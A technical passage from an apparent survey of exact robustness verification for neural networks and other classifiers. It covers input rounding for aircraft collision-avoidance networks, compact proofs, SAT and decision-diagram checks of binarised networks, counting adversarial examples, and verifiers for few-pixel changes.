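| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

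Adversarial training mainly made the network resistant to HotFlip. For about two thirds of the reviews whose labels HotFlip failed to change, some other combination of errors changed the label. In one review, which complained of having seen something a million times, changing "seen" to "sern" turned the label from negative to positive, and HotFlip had missed this. Interval training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by about five points, but HotFlip's figure for that network's robustness was exact.

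### Rounding the inputs of an aircraft controller

Continuous inputs have to be made finite before a program can enumerate them. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, did this for networks like those of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. They put a rounding step in front of the network that moves each sensor reading to the nearest value on a fixed grid. The grid is the one used by the lookup table that the network was trained to replace. It has 32 distances to the other aircraft, 41 directions, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, which makes

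32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 states.

Whatever the sensors report, the network never receives any other input.

The original networks' training data was unavailable for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard generated their own table with modified open-source software. They trained a small network with five hidden layers of 50 units and a large one with seven layers of 100. For comparison, they ran ReluVal, a verifier from 2018, on one property, which requires a nearby intruder to trigger the advisory "strong left" even if the previous advisory was "weak right".

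| Method | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, one property | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Enumeration, the property's 60 states | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Enumeration, all 860,672 states | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

Enumeration used one processor core and ReluVal used several. ReluVal took 275 times as long on the larger network as on the smaller one, while full enumeration took only 2.3 times as long, because enumeration time depends on how long the network takes to run once, not on how many units are undecided. The outputs from one pass over the grid can also be used to check any number of such properties.

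The two methods prove different things, since ReluVal's result covers the network without rounding. Verifiers have also become much faster since then.

Rounding can move a permitted input outside a property's range, and the program still has to check the rounded input. Jia and Rinard define the set correctly, but the 60 states they used for the timing are only the grid points inside the range. The property allows directions from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and the grid's directions are about 0.157 apart. A reading of −0.4 therefore rounds to −0.471, which is not among the 60 states. Adding the states with that direction brings the total to at least 90. The extra states hardly affect the running time, but a proof that left them out would not cover every permitted input.

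### Exactness and the cost of rounding

Most verifiers model arithmetic as exact, but computers round the result of almost every step, so the verifiers' proofs can be wrong. Enumeration runs the program itself, numerical errors included, so its verdict can be exact for the deployed code.

This holds only if the check uses the same code and hardware as the aircraft, or accurately simulates them, because precision, batch size and hardware can all change a network's outputs (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025). Jia and Rinard measured their timings on a workstation that processed many states at once, so a proof for an aircraft would need a new run on the aircraft's system.

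The drawback is that the guarantee covers a different classifier. Suppose the example network with c = 1.5 rounds each input to −1, 0 or 1, leaving only nine possible inputs. When x2 = 0, the original network changes its label at x1 = 0.75, but the rounded one changes it at 0.5. At (0.6, 0), the original margin is 0.3, while the rounded network rounds the point to (1, 0) and has a margin of −0.5. For c = 2.5, the lowest of the nine margins is 0.5, so running the network on all nine inputs proves the rounded network robust throughout the square.

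In the aircraft system, directions on the grid are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the other aircraft's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because, in earlier simulations, looking up the nearest entry in the original table gave effective advice. They did not simulate flights with their own networks. At grid points, the small network gave the same action as the table in 96.87 per cent of states and the large one in 98.54 per cent. The disagreements come from replacing the table with a network, since rounding does not change a grid point. Rounding added about 2 per cent to the running time.

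A finer grid would reduce the rounding error. Halving the spacing for all five inputs would multiply the number of states by 2^5 = 32, to about 27.5 million, which the large network could process in 28 seconds. With 20 inputs, halving the spacing would multiply the number of states by about a million.

Checking a network on every cell of the input space takes much more computation if inputs are not rounded, because each cell still contains infinitely many inputs. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) describes such a check for a related system that gives aircraft instructions to climb or descend. The check used 3.65 million cells and 32.8 million Reluplex queries, and took 175 CPU-hours. By comparison, running a network once per cell would take about four seconds at a million runs per second.

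That study also followed the aircraft through time and proved that no collision occurs under certain assumptions about acceleration. Checking each advisory separately cannot show this, because a series of individually reasonable advisories may still lead to a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) starts from collisions on a grid of positions, speeds and headings, searches backwards for a path from a permitted starting state, and finds that the early networks can allow a collision.

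### Brute force as a baseline for shorter proofs

Researchers who want to prove facts about a network without running it on every input use enumeration as their baseline. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to check them all. The proofs that are shorter than this full check give a lower bound on the share of all inputs that a model gets right, which is a bound on overall accuracy and not on robustness within a ball.

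| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% | 2^47 (140 trillion) |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2^25 (34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21 (2 million) |

The cubic proof relies on these transformers having a single attention layer, which takes a weighted average of the four positions. Gross and colleagues proved that if such a model is right on certain simple sequences, it is also right on sequences that mix them. A simple sequence contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input (5, 9, 20, 12), the proof checks sequences such as (5, 5, 20, 12) and (9, 9, 20, 12). The number of combinations to check grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. The bound is lower than the true accuracy because a model can be right on the mixture even if it is wrong on one of the simple sequences.

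The sub-cubic proofs also use an explanation of how the models work. The models attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. A proof can therefore replace the full table of attention scores with a simple approximation based on the size of each number. The individual approximation errors are small, but the proof must assume they all add up in the most harmful way, as interval bounds do. In some versions the proved accuracy falls almost to zero.

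Shorter proofs become essential as the input grows. With 20 numbers instead of four, checking every input would take about 2^148 operations, which is infeasible. The cubic proof still guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to networks that compute the result of combining two rearrangements of five objects. The 120 possible rearrangements give only 14,400 inputs. Their proof ran three times as fast as enumeration and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. The time saved has little practical value because enumeration is already quick. The proof is more useful as a test of their explanation of the networks, because they could not derive any meaningful guarantee from earlier explanations alone.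 *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) extends compact proofs to crosscoders, which describe a network's internal activity as a combination of separate features.

### From 8-bit pixels to real-valued ones

Checking every permitted input is enough to verify robustness when the inputs are finite in number, the total running time is practical and the program always gives the same output for the same input. Changing one pixel of a digit image with 256 brightness levels meets these conditions. *AESOP* (2023) reports checking all 28 × 28 × 256 = 200,704 possibilities for each of the 10,000 MNIST test images. One network mislabelled 0.22 per cent of the unaltered images, but a one-pixel change could make it mislabel 2.16 per cent.

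Trying only every tenth brightness level and leaving out pixels near the edge found 99.1 per cent of these attacks in a tenth of the time. But a search that skips inputs can miss adversarial examples, so it can't prove that an image has none. If two pixels change at once, each image has about 20 billion possibilities, which would take five and a half hours to check at a million a second.

A pixel that can take any real value between 0 and 1 has infinitely many possible values, but a computer can store only finitely many of them. The web post *floating points between zero and one* puts the number at 1,065,353,216 for the usual 32-bit format. Running a network on all of these values would take about 18 minutes for one pixel, nearly ten days for all 784 pixels changed one at a time, and about 36,000 years for a single pair of pixels changed together. Checking every value of one 32-bit input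 is practical in other software too. *RLIBM-32* (2021) reports correctly rounded results on every 32-bit input for ten mathematical functions, while some standard libraries gave wrong results on millions of inputs.

Checking a finite set of values can sometimes cover every value of a real-valued pixel. As one input of a ReLU network changes, the margin follows a series of straight segments, so its lowest value is at the end of a segment. The ExactLine method in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* finds these segments exactly. In the example network with x2 = 0, the margin bends only at x1 = 0, so checking x1 = −1, 0 and 1 covers every value between −1 and 1.

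A binarised network, whose units output only −1 or 1, can take even less work to check, because its label can change only where some unit switches. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) uses this to check in polynomial time whether a patch of uniform colour placed over part of an image can change the label. In its example, one unit switches when the colour value is −1.5 and another when it is −1, so testing −1.6, −1.5 and −1 covers every real value.

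For ReLU networks, however, the number of segments can grow exponentially with depth. The function

2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying it n times in a row produces 2^n segments with only 2n units, so 60 units can produce more than a billion. Each segment can stand for one way of assigning true or false to n variables, which turns a question about n variables into a question about one real number. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single real input and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the difficulty remains when no layer has more than three units. Unless P = NP, then, no method can be both exact and fast for every ReLU network, even if only one real-valued pixel may change.

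## 2018 to 2026: exact checks for Boolean classifiers

Enumeration checks every input separately, so it becomes too slow when more than a few bits can flip. If a classifier's internal values are also only 0 or 1, a program can treat the whole classifier as a logical formula and check many inputs at once. The simplest case is a Boolean classifier, which takes n yes-or-no features and outputs 0 or 1.

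### Flip distance and average robustness

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, define the robustness of a Boolean classifier f at an input x as the smallest number of bit flips that changes its output:

r(x) = min over x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x) of d(x, x′)

where d is the Hamming distance. If f gives the same output for every input, r(x) is infinite. The classifier is locally robust at x within k flips exactly when r(x) is greater than k. The average robustness of f is the mean of r(x) over all 2^n inputs.

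Their example is a neuron with three inputs, A, B and C. Its weights are 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and its threshold is 0.52, but it behaves the same as a simpler rule that outputs 1 when A + B − C ≥ 1.

| Input (A, B, C) | A + B − C | Output | A nearest input with the other output | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |
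| (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |

The robustness is 2 at (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and 1 at the other six inputs, so the average is 10/8 = 1.25.

### Why flip distance is hard to compute

For a single neuron, the flip distance r(x) is easy to compute, because one can make the most harmful flips first and count them until the output changes. For Boolean classifiers in general, deciding whether r(x) exceeds k is coNP-complete, like deciding whether a ReLU network is robust.

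A "no" answer has a short proof, namely an input at most k flips away with a different output. The problem is also as hard as any other in coNP, because a standard coNP-complete problem can be converted into it. That problem is deciding whether a logical formula F, made of "and" conditions joined by "or", is true under every assignment of its n variables. The conversion adds a new variable p and uses the classifier "F or p", which outputs 1 at any input with p = 1. If F is always true, the classifier never outputs 0, so r is infinite at such an input. Otherwise some assignment makes F false, and at most n + 1 flips lead from the input to that assignment with p = 0. So r exceeds n + 1 exactly when F is always true.

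This proof works only if the flip limit grows with the number of features. For a fixed limit, such as three flips, checking every allowed combination of flips takes polynomial time, although it may still be too slow to use.

Computing average robustness is harder still. Let the classifier be "F and p", where F can now be any formula. Every input with output 1 has robustness 1, because switching p off makes the output 0. The sum of the robustness of those inputs is therefore the number of assignments that satisfy F. Counting these assignments is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

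Neural networks restricted to two values are still hard to verify. In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) build logical formulas from units that output −1 or 1. A unit that computes the sign of x1 + x2 + x3 + 2 outputs −1 only if all three inputs are −1, so it acts as "or". A unit that computes the sign of the sum of m inputs minus (m − 1) outputs 1 only if all of them are 1, so it acts as "and". Deciding whether some input makes such a network output 1 is therefore NP-complete. They also prove, using a rectangle as large as the image, that it is NP-complete to decide whether covering a rectangle of an image with arbitrary pixel values can change the label. If the whole rectangle must have one colour, their method decides this in polynomial time.

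### Turning a binarised network into a formula

In a binarised network, each weight and hidden-unit output is either −1 or 1. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) translates such networks exactly into logical formulas for a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy a formula or proves that none exist.

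The translation works because a unit whose weights are all −1 or 1 only has to count. In the three-input neuron, A + B − C ≥ 1 is the same condition as

A + B + (1 − C) ≥ 2

which means that at least two of the statements "A", "B" and "not C" are true. Real networks also rescale and shift each sum by real numbers before taking its sign. But the sum itself is a whole number, so rounding the threshold up to the next whole number leaves every output unchanged.

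To express counting in pure logic, the translation adds helper variables. The variable s(i, j) means that at least j of the first i statements are true. This holds if at least j of the first i − 1 statements are true, or if at least j − 1 of them are true and statement i is true. The same construction handles the limit on the number of flips, since that is also a count.

The solver then searches for values that follow the network's rules, with an input at most k flips from x and an output different from that of x. Suppose x is (1, 1, 0). All three statements are true for this input, and each flip makes one of them false. With k = 1, at least two statements stay true, but an output of 0 requires at most one to be true. No values meet all the conditions, which proves that no single flip changes the output. With k = 2, the solver can return (1, 0, 1), whose output is 0. Repeating the search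 for different values of k gives the exact robustness, which is 2 in this example.

In their experiments, Narodytska and colleagues limited the ℓ∞ size of a change instead of the number of flips. They tested 200 images of handwritten digits on a network with five fully connected layers. When each pixel could change by up to one brightness level, the SAT solver settled 180 images, either by finding an adversarial example or by proving that none exists, and an integer-programming solver settled 130. When each pixel could change by up to five levels, the SAT solver settled 191 and the integer-programming solver 165.

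### Faster solvers and easier networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, changed both the solver and the training. Their solver, MiniSatCS, handles counts directly instead of splitting them into helper variables, keeping a running total of the true and false statements for each neuron. For example, if the three-input neuron must output 1 and A is already false, the solver immediately sets B to true and C to false.

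Changes to training had a larger effect. Removing weights makes a network easier to verify, but how much easier depends on which layers they come from. Jia and Rinard compared two methods that each set about four fifths of a small MNIST network's weights to zero. One removed 16 per cent of the first layer's weights, and the other removed 91 per cent. Verification took an average of 756 seconds per image for the first network and 0.002 seconds for the second, while their accuracy on unaltered images differed by only a quarter of a percentage point.

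They also penalised high thresholds, because a unit that needs two true statements out of a hundred is usually settled sooner than one that needs fifty. On a larger MNIST network, the penalty lowered the average threshold from 148 to 2.7 and the average solving time from about 40 minutes to 0.005 seconds. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.88 to 96.26 per cent.

The next table compares their small convolutional network with a real-valued network of the same design, which other researchers had trained to be robust and easy to verify with a mixed-integer solver. The first figure in each pair is for the binarised network.

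| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.44% / 98.68% | 89.29% / 94.33% | 0.016 / 5.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.31% / 97.33% | 66.42% / 80.68% | 0.015 / 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.58% / 61.12% | 26.13% / 45.93% | 0.027 / 66 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 37.75% / 40.45% | 18.93% / 20.27% | 0.033 / 61 |

Jia and Rinard took the times for the real-valued networks from the earlier publication, so the hardware may differ, but that is unlikely to explain several-hundredfold differences. They call the certified accuracies comparable "in most cases", but for these small networks that is true only of the last row. Larger binarised networks did better, certifying 77.59 per cent on MNIST at 0.3 and 22.55 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The CNN-7 in the 2026 verification competition certified 35.49 per cent at 8/255.

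The exact results also showed that an attack can badly overestimate the robustness of a binarised network. The sign function is flat on both sides of its jump, so PGD has to use the slope of a smooth substitute. With the usual substitute, the larger CIFAR-10 network had 22.79 per cent accuracy under PGD at 8/255, but its true robust accuracy was 11.13 per cent. With a better substitute, used in both training and the attack, accuracy was 24.69 per cent under PGD and true robust accuracy was 20.08 per cent. When Jia and Rinard added adversarial examples from the solver to the training data, true robust accuracy rose to 22.55 per cent.

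A SAT solver can also check systems that combine several networks. Jia and Rinard tested a pair of MNIST networks that together reject any image on which they disagree, so an attacker has to make both give the same wrong label. At a radius of 0.3, this was possible for 17.21 per cent of the test images, compared with 22.41 per cent for the better network alone.

### One pass through a decision diagram

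A SAT solver has to start a new search for each input, whereas a decision diagram takes more work to build but can then be used to answer questions about every input. A decision diagram is a graph in which each node tests one feature and has one edge for the value 0 and another for the value 1. Following the edges that match an input's values leads from the root to a leaf that gives the output. In an ordered diagram, every path tests the features in the same order, and identical parts of the graph are merged.

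The three-input neuron needs only four nodes. The root tests A. If A is 1, the next node, B₁, tests B and leads to output 1 if B is 1. If A is 0, the next node, B₀, tests B and leads to output 0 if B is 0. The remaining edges from B₁ and B₀ both lead to the fourth node, which tests C and leads to output 1 if C is 0.

To find the robustness at an input with output 1, start at the leaves. The leaf for 0 has distance 0 and the leaf for 1 has infinite distance. Each node then takes the cheaper of two options: keep the input's value and add nothing, or flip it and add 1. At (1, 1, 0) the calculation is:

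| Node | Cost of keeping the bit | Cost of flipping it | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | infinite | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| B₁ | infinite | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| B₀ | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |

The distance at the root, 2, is the robustness. The computation time grows in proportion to the number of nodes, even if the diagram covers 2^256 inputs.

Computing average robustness takes repeated operations on the diagram. H1 is the set of inputs with output 1, H2 contains the members of H1 that stay in H1 after any single flip, H3 contains the members of H2 that stay in H2 after any single flip, and so on. Each Hk contains exactly the inputs with output 1 and robustness of at least k. For the neuron, H1 has four members, H2 contains only (1, 1, 0), and H3 is empty. Three inputs therefore have robustness 1 and one has robustness 2, for a total of 5. The inputs with output 0 also total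 5, so the average over all eight inputs is again 10/8.

### Two digit classifiers with similar accuracy

Shi and colleagues applied this method to 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white images of handwritten digits. They trained two small convolutional networks to tell 1 from 2, using the same design but different random starting weights. They built a diagram for each neuron, then combined these into a sentential decision diagram for the whole network. This type of diagram is more general than an ordered one and can be exponentially smaller.

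| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the diagram | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness over all 2^256 images | 11.77 flips | 3.62 flips |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 flips | 13 flips |
| Average robustness over test images | 4.47 flips | 2.61 flips |

The accuracies differ by 1.25 percentage points, but the first network's average robustness is more than three times as high. But almost all of the 2^256 images look like random noise, and Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023) argue in *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* that an average over them has little practical meaning. They prefer an average over a sample from the dataset. On the test images, the first network's average robustness is still 1.7 times as high. For some test images, flipping one well-chosen pixel changed the second network's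 label.

A diagram can also show that some labels are too hard to change. Another network from the study distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.74 per cent accuracy. Shi and colleagues took an image of a 0 and found three pixels that, when white, make the network output 0 whatever the other 253 pixels are. They then drew a 1 using the other pixels, and the network still labelled it 0.

### How large the diagrams become

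The diagrams in this study were small, but a diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features. Its size depends heavily on the order in which it tests them. One example is the condition that at least one of twenty pairs, (a1, b1) to (a20, b20), has both members equal to 1. Testing the two members of each pair together takes 40 nodes. Testing all the a's before any b takes about two million, because each combination of a's leaves a different condition on the b's. Finding the best order is NP-hard.

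Even one neuron can need a diagram with about 2^(n/2) nodes for n inputs. If the weights and the threshold are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to W, about n·W nodes are enough. Real weights can be converted to whole numbers by keeping only a few digits and multiplying by a power of ten, but each extra digit multiplies W by about ten. Shi and colleagues tried this with a single neuron that used all 256 pixels to classify images as 0 or 1. Accuracy was about 97.8 per cent with one digit of precision and 98.6 per cent with two. With five digits, all ten runs ran out of memory.

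Tang and colleagues build smaller diagrams for neurons whose weighted sum never comes close to the threshold. Their method does not require a good order in advance, but it examines all 2^n possible inputs to a neuron that reads n binary values. This is practical for a three-by-three image filter, which has 512 possible inputs, but not for a neuron that reads 256 pixels.

### Counting the adversarial examples

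Flip distance measures how far away the nearest adversarial example is, but not how many there are. Model counting, which counts the assignments that satisfy a formula, gives the share of the ball that a classifier mislabels. For the three-input neuron, the ball of radius 2 around (1, 1, 0) contains seven inputs. The neuron outputs 0 for only the three inputs at distance 2, so it mislabels 3/7 of the ball, or about 43 per cent. It mislabels none of the inputs in the ball of radius 1.

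Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, argue that a yes-or-no verdict is not very informative because an adversarial example almost always exists. The share of inputs in the epsilon-ball that are adversarial is useful for estimating the effect of random faults, such as flipped bits in a damaged sensor. It is a poor measure of security because an attacker needs only one adversarial example among trillions of inputs.

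*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) introduced NPAQ, the first tool to count adversarial examples in binarised networks. NPAQ turns the network and the property into a formula and estimates the number of solutions. The translation has to be stricter than for an ordinary SAT query, because if the helper variables could take several values for the same input, the solver would count that input more than once. According to the survey *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020), NPAQ can also measure fairness and the effectiveness of trojan attacks, in which someone plants hidden behaviour in a network.

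NPAQ's estimates come with a margin of error and a confidence level. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, each estimate was supposed to have at least an 80 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. They could check this because their own tool, BDD4BNN, counts exactly by building decision diagrams. Of the 115 cases that NPAQ finished, 89 (77 per cent) were within the margin. With so few cases, the three-point shortfall could easily be chance. BDD4BNN was 5 to 1,340 times as fast as NPAQ.

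BDD4BNN builds one diagram per class, restricted to the inputs in the Hamming ball. Zhang and colleagues tested it on black-and-white MNIST digits, some of them shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. The next table gives the average time for ten images and compares it with the time enumeration would take at a million inputs per second, the speed assumed in the previous section.

| Network | Flips | Inputs in the ball | BDD4BNN | Enumeration |
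|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 inputs, 100 hidden units | 2 | 5,051 | 0.65 s | 0.005 s |
| | 4 | 4.1 million | 11 minutes | 4 s |
| | 6 | 1.3 billion | out of memory | 21 minutes |
| 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 30 to 50 units | 2 | 307,721 | 5.5 s | 0.3 s |
| | 4 | 15.7 billion | 6.6 s | 4.4 hours |
| | 6 | 319 trillion | 4 minutes | 10 years |

Enumeration would be faster than the diagrams at every radius on the network with 100 inputs, but the diagrams make possible a check that is infeasible by enumeration on the network with 784. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of units per layer probably matters most, and the larger image feeds into only 30 units. A diagram for the entire input space is much harder to build. Building one for a network with 36 inputs took three hours and 153 million nodes, and an attempt with 64 inputs exceeded the eight-hour limit.

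For eight of the ten full-size images, BDD4BNN proved that no change of up to six pixels produces a wrong label. Flipping a single pixel was enough to make the network mislabel a ninth image, and it already mislabelled the tenth. The network's accuracy on the whole test set was 88.23 per cent, which is low for MNIST.

Errors on unaltered images also affect the averages that Zhang and colleagues report, because these averages count every input the network mislabels. A network with 71.1 per cent accuracy mislabelled an average of 44.76 per cent of the inputs within two flips. But it had mislabelled six of the ten images before any flip, so most of this figure reflects ordinary mistakes.

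### Networks made of logic gates

Each unit in a logic gate network is already a logical operation on two bits, such as "and" or "exclusive or", so the network does not need to be translated into counts. The connections are random and stay fixed. During training each unit is a weighted mixture of all 16 possible operations, and afterwards it keeps only one. The last layer has a block of gates for each class, and the network predicts the class whose block has the most gates switched on.

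Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, tested logic gate networks on five tables of personal data, including credit and income records. They turned numerical entries into bits and used three layers of 50 to 300 gates each. They checked pairs of similar inputs across the whole input space, a form of global robustness, rather than a ball around one input. For example, they checked whether two people who differ only in ethnicity can get different predictions. They searched for the lowest confidence above which no such pair gets different predictions, where confidence is the winning class's share of all the output gates that are on.

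For the four larger datasets, the SAT solver completed all these fairness searches within eight hours. For German Credit, which has only 1,000 records but 16 features, it generally failed on networks with more than 100 gates per layer. Individual queries on two example networks took less than ten seconds. Enlarging the last layer increased the solving time far more than enlarging the earlier ones, because the solver has to compare the number of gates that are on in each block. Enlarging the last layer also gave slightly higher accuracy on the income data, 83.4 per cent against 82.6.

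The largest of these networks has only 900 gates, and the study covers no images. It therefore shows that the method works for small tables of data, but not that it would work for an image classifier of useful accuracy.

### Decision trees and forests

A decision tree tests one feature of an input at a time until it reaches a leaf with a label. Its flip distance is easy to compute by counting the flips needed to reach each leaf with a different label and taking the smallest count. A random forest takes a vote among many trees, and boosted trees give the votes different weights. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) proves that finding the nearest input with a different label takes polynomial time for a single tree but is NP-hard for forests and boosted trees, because votes can express any logical formula. If each of m clauses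 has its own tree and another m − 1 trees always vote 0, the forest outputs 1 only if every clause is true.

Exact checks are still possible, because a forest's vote is a count like that of a binarised unit. If one tree votes 1 when A is 1, another when B is 1 and a third when C is 0, the forest computes the same function as the three-input neuron, so the neuron's SAT query and decision diagram work for it too. Trees can also test numerical features, such as whether an age is below 40. Each tree contains finitely many such tests, so a solver can treat each result as a yes-or-no variable and add rules that exclude impossible combinations, such as an age below 40 but not below 50.

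## 2019 to 2026: changes to a few pixels

An attacker who can only flip bits has finitely many options, but most images have more than two brightness levels. Suppose an attacker may change at most k pixels of a greyscale image, each to any value between 0 and 1. The attacker then has infinitely many options, because the values are continuous even though the choice of pixels is finite.

For any fixed choice of k pixels, the permitted images form a k-dimensional box. The Hamming ball is the union of these boxes, and there are 2.4 trillion of them for five pixels out of 784. Checking images one by one cannot cover the ball, because each box contains infinitely many. The ball is also not convex. On the two-input example network with k = 1, it is a cross that contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them. Most verifiers are designed for a convex set such as a single box, but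 the smallest box around the whole ball contains every valid image, so no classifier that uses more than one label is robust over it.

### The exact minimum of a linear function

The linear bounds described earlier end by minimising a linear function over the ball, and this step remains easy. Changing one pixel lowers the function most when the pixel moves to 0 if its weight is positive, or to 1 if its weight is negative. This largest decrease is the pixel's drop. The minimum over the ball is the value at the original image minus the sum of the k largest drops. For a colour pixel, the drop is the sum of the decreases from its three channels.

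Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, give an example with three inputs between −1 and 1. The function 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 7·x3 equals 3.95 at the original input (−0.3, 0, 0.65), and the drops are 1.4, 3 and 11.55. With k = 2, three ways of describing the permitted changes give different minima:

| Set of inputs | Amount subtracted | Minimum |
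|---|---|---|
| The Hamming ball | 3 + 11.55 | −10.6 |
| The box around it | 1.4 + 3 + 11.55 | −12 |
| A stretched ℓ1 diamond around it | 2 × 11.55 | −19.15 |

The smallest convex set containing the ball is provably the overlap of the box and the diamond. With many inputs, the diamond has almost the same volume as this overlap, but it gives a much looser bound because it allows one input to use the whole budget and leave its valid range.

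On the example network with k = 1, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −1 and 1. The linear lower bound on the margin is c − 1 − x1. Its minimum is c − 2, which is also the exact minimum margin. For c = 2.5, this bound proves robustness when either input may change alone, although linear bounds returned "unknown" when both could change.

### Why this bound is not enough

On larger networks, the bound is too weak even with the exact minimum, because the relaxation of the hidden units is too loose. Suppose each of 100 inputs feeds its own ReLU, and each input starts at 0 and can range from −1 to 1. If only one input changes, the outputs add up to at most 1. But any input might be the one that changes, so all 100 units are undecided, and each triangle allows an output of 1/2 even when its input stays at 0. The linear bound on the sum is therefore 50.5. Increasing k also loosens the relaxation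 of units that combine many pixels, because each extra change widens the range of the unit's input and makes its triangle larger.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the bound with k = 1 on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks. On a fully connected MNIST network trained with PGD, the bound proved robustness for 94 of the 97 balls that an exact verifier had found robust. It proved robustness for none of the 94 such balls on the largest convolutional MNIST network and none of the 61 on a CIFAR-10 network.

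The bound works much better when only a small group of pixels can change. If the attacker can change only one input, from a fixed group of ten, the other 90 units stay at 0 and the bound in the example above falls from 50.5 to 5.5. Exact verifiers therefore divide the pixels into groups.

### Covering designs

If a classifier is robust when all the pixels in a group may change at once, it is also robust when any k of them change. One proof about a large group can therefore settle many small ones. A covering design is a list of groups chosen so that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one of them. With seven pixels and k = 2, these seven triples are enough:

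{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}

Each of the 21 pairs appears in exactly one triple, so seven proofs do the work of 21.

The reduction is far greater for a real image. A group of 50 pixels contains 2.1 million sets of five, so covering every set of five in a 784-pixel image takes at least 1.15 million such groups, instead of 2.4 trillion boxes. With groups of 100, the minimum is about 32,000. But a proof is more likely to fail for a larger group, since more pixels can change together.

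*Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) uses this idea in Calzone, which it describes as the first sound and complete verifier for few-pixel changes. Calzone first tests sample groups of different sizes to estimate how often a proof succeeds and how long it takes, then calculates which sizes should minimise the total time. It passes the box for each group to an existing ℓ∞ verifier. The box allows every pixel in the group to change, so a proof can fail even when no few-pixel adversarial example exists. When a proof fails, Calzone covers the group with smaller ones and tries again. If a group of only k pixels still fails, a mixed-integer solver decides the case exactly.

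Calzone usually finished within a few minutes for k up to 5, though the hardest cases took hours. A mixed-integer solver used alone was already too slow at k = 3.

Its successor CoVerD, from *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), starts from coverings whose groups can differ in size. It predicts the group sizes each candidate covering would have and picks the covering with the lowest estimated running time. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen then added their exact minimum, so the verifier considers only k changes within each group instead of changes to the whole group. Larger groups then passed verification, and on CoVerD's hardest benchmarks this version ran 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast as the original CoVerD.

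### FocusBranch

These tools all need groups that contain every changed pixel. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) dropped this requirement. Its verifier, FocusBranch, uses a form of branch and bound. Each case, or node, consists of a set of pixels called the focus set and a number called the level. At level l, at most k − l of the changed pixels may lie outside the focus set.

With eight pixels and k = 4, a node with focus set {1, 3, 7, 8} and level 2 includes changes to pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, because only two of them are outside the set. It excludes changes to pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7, because three are outside.

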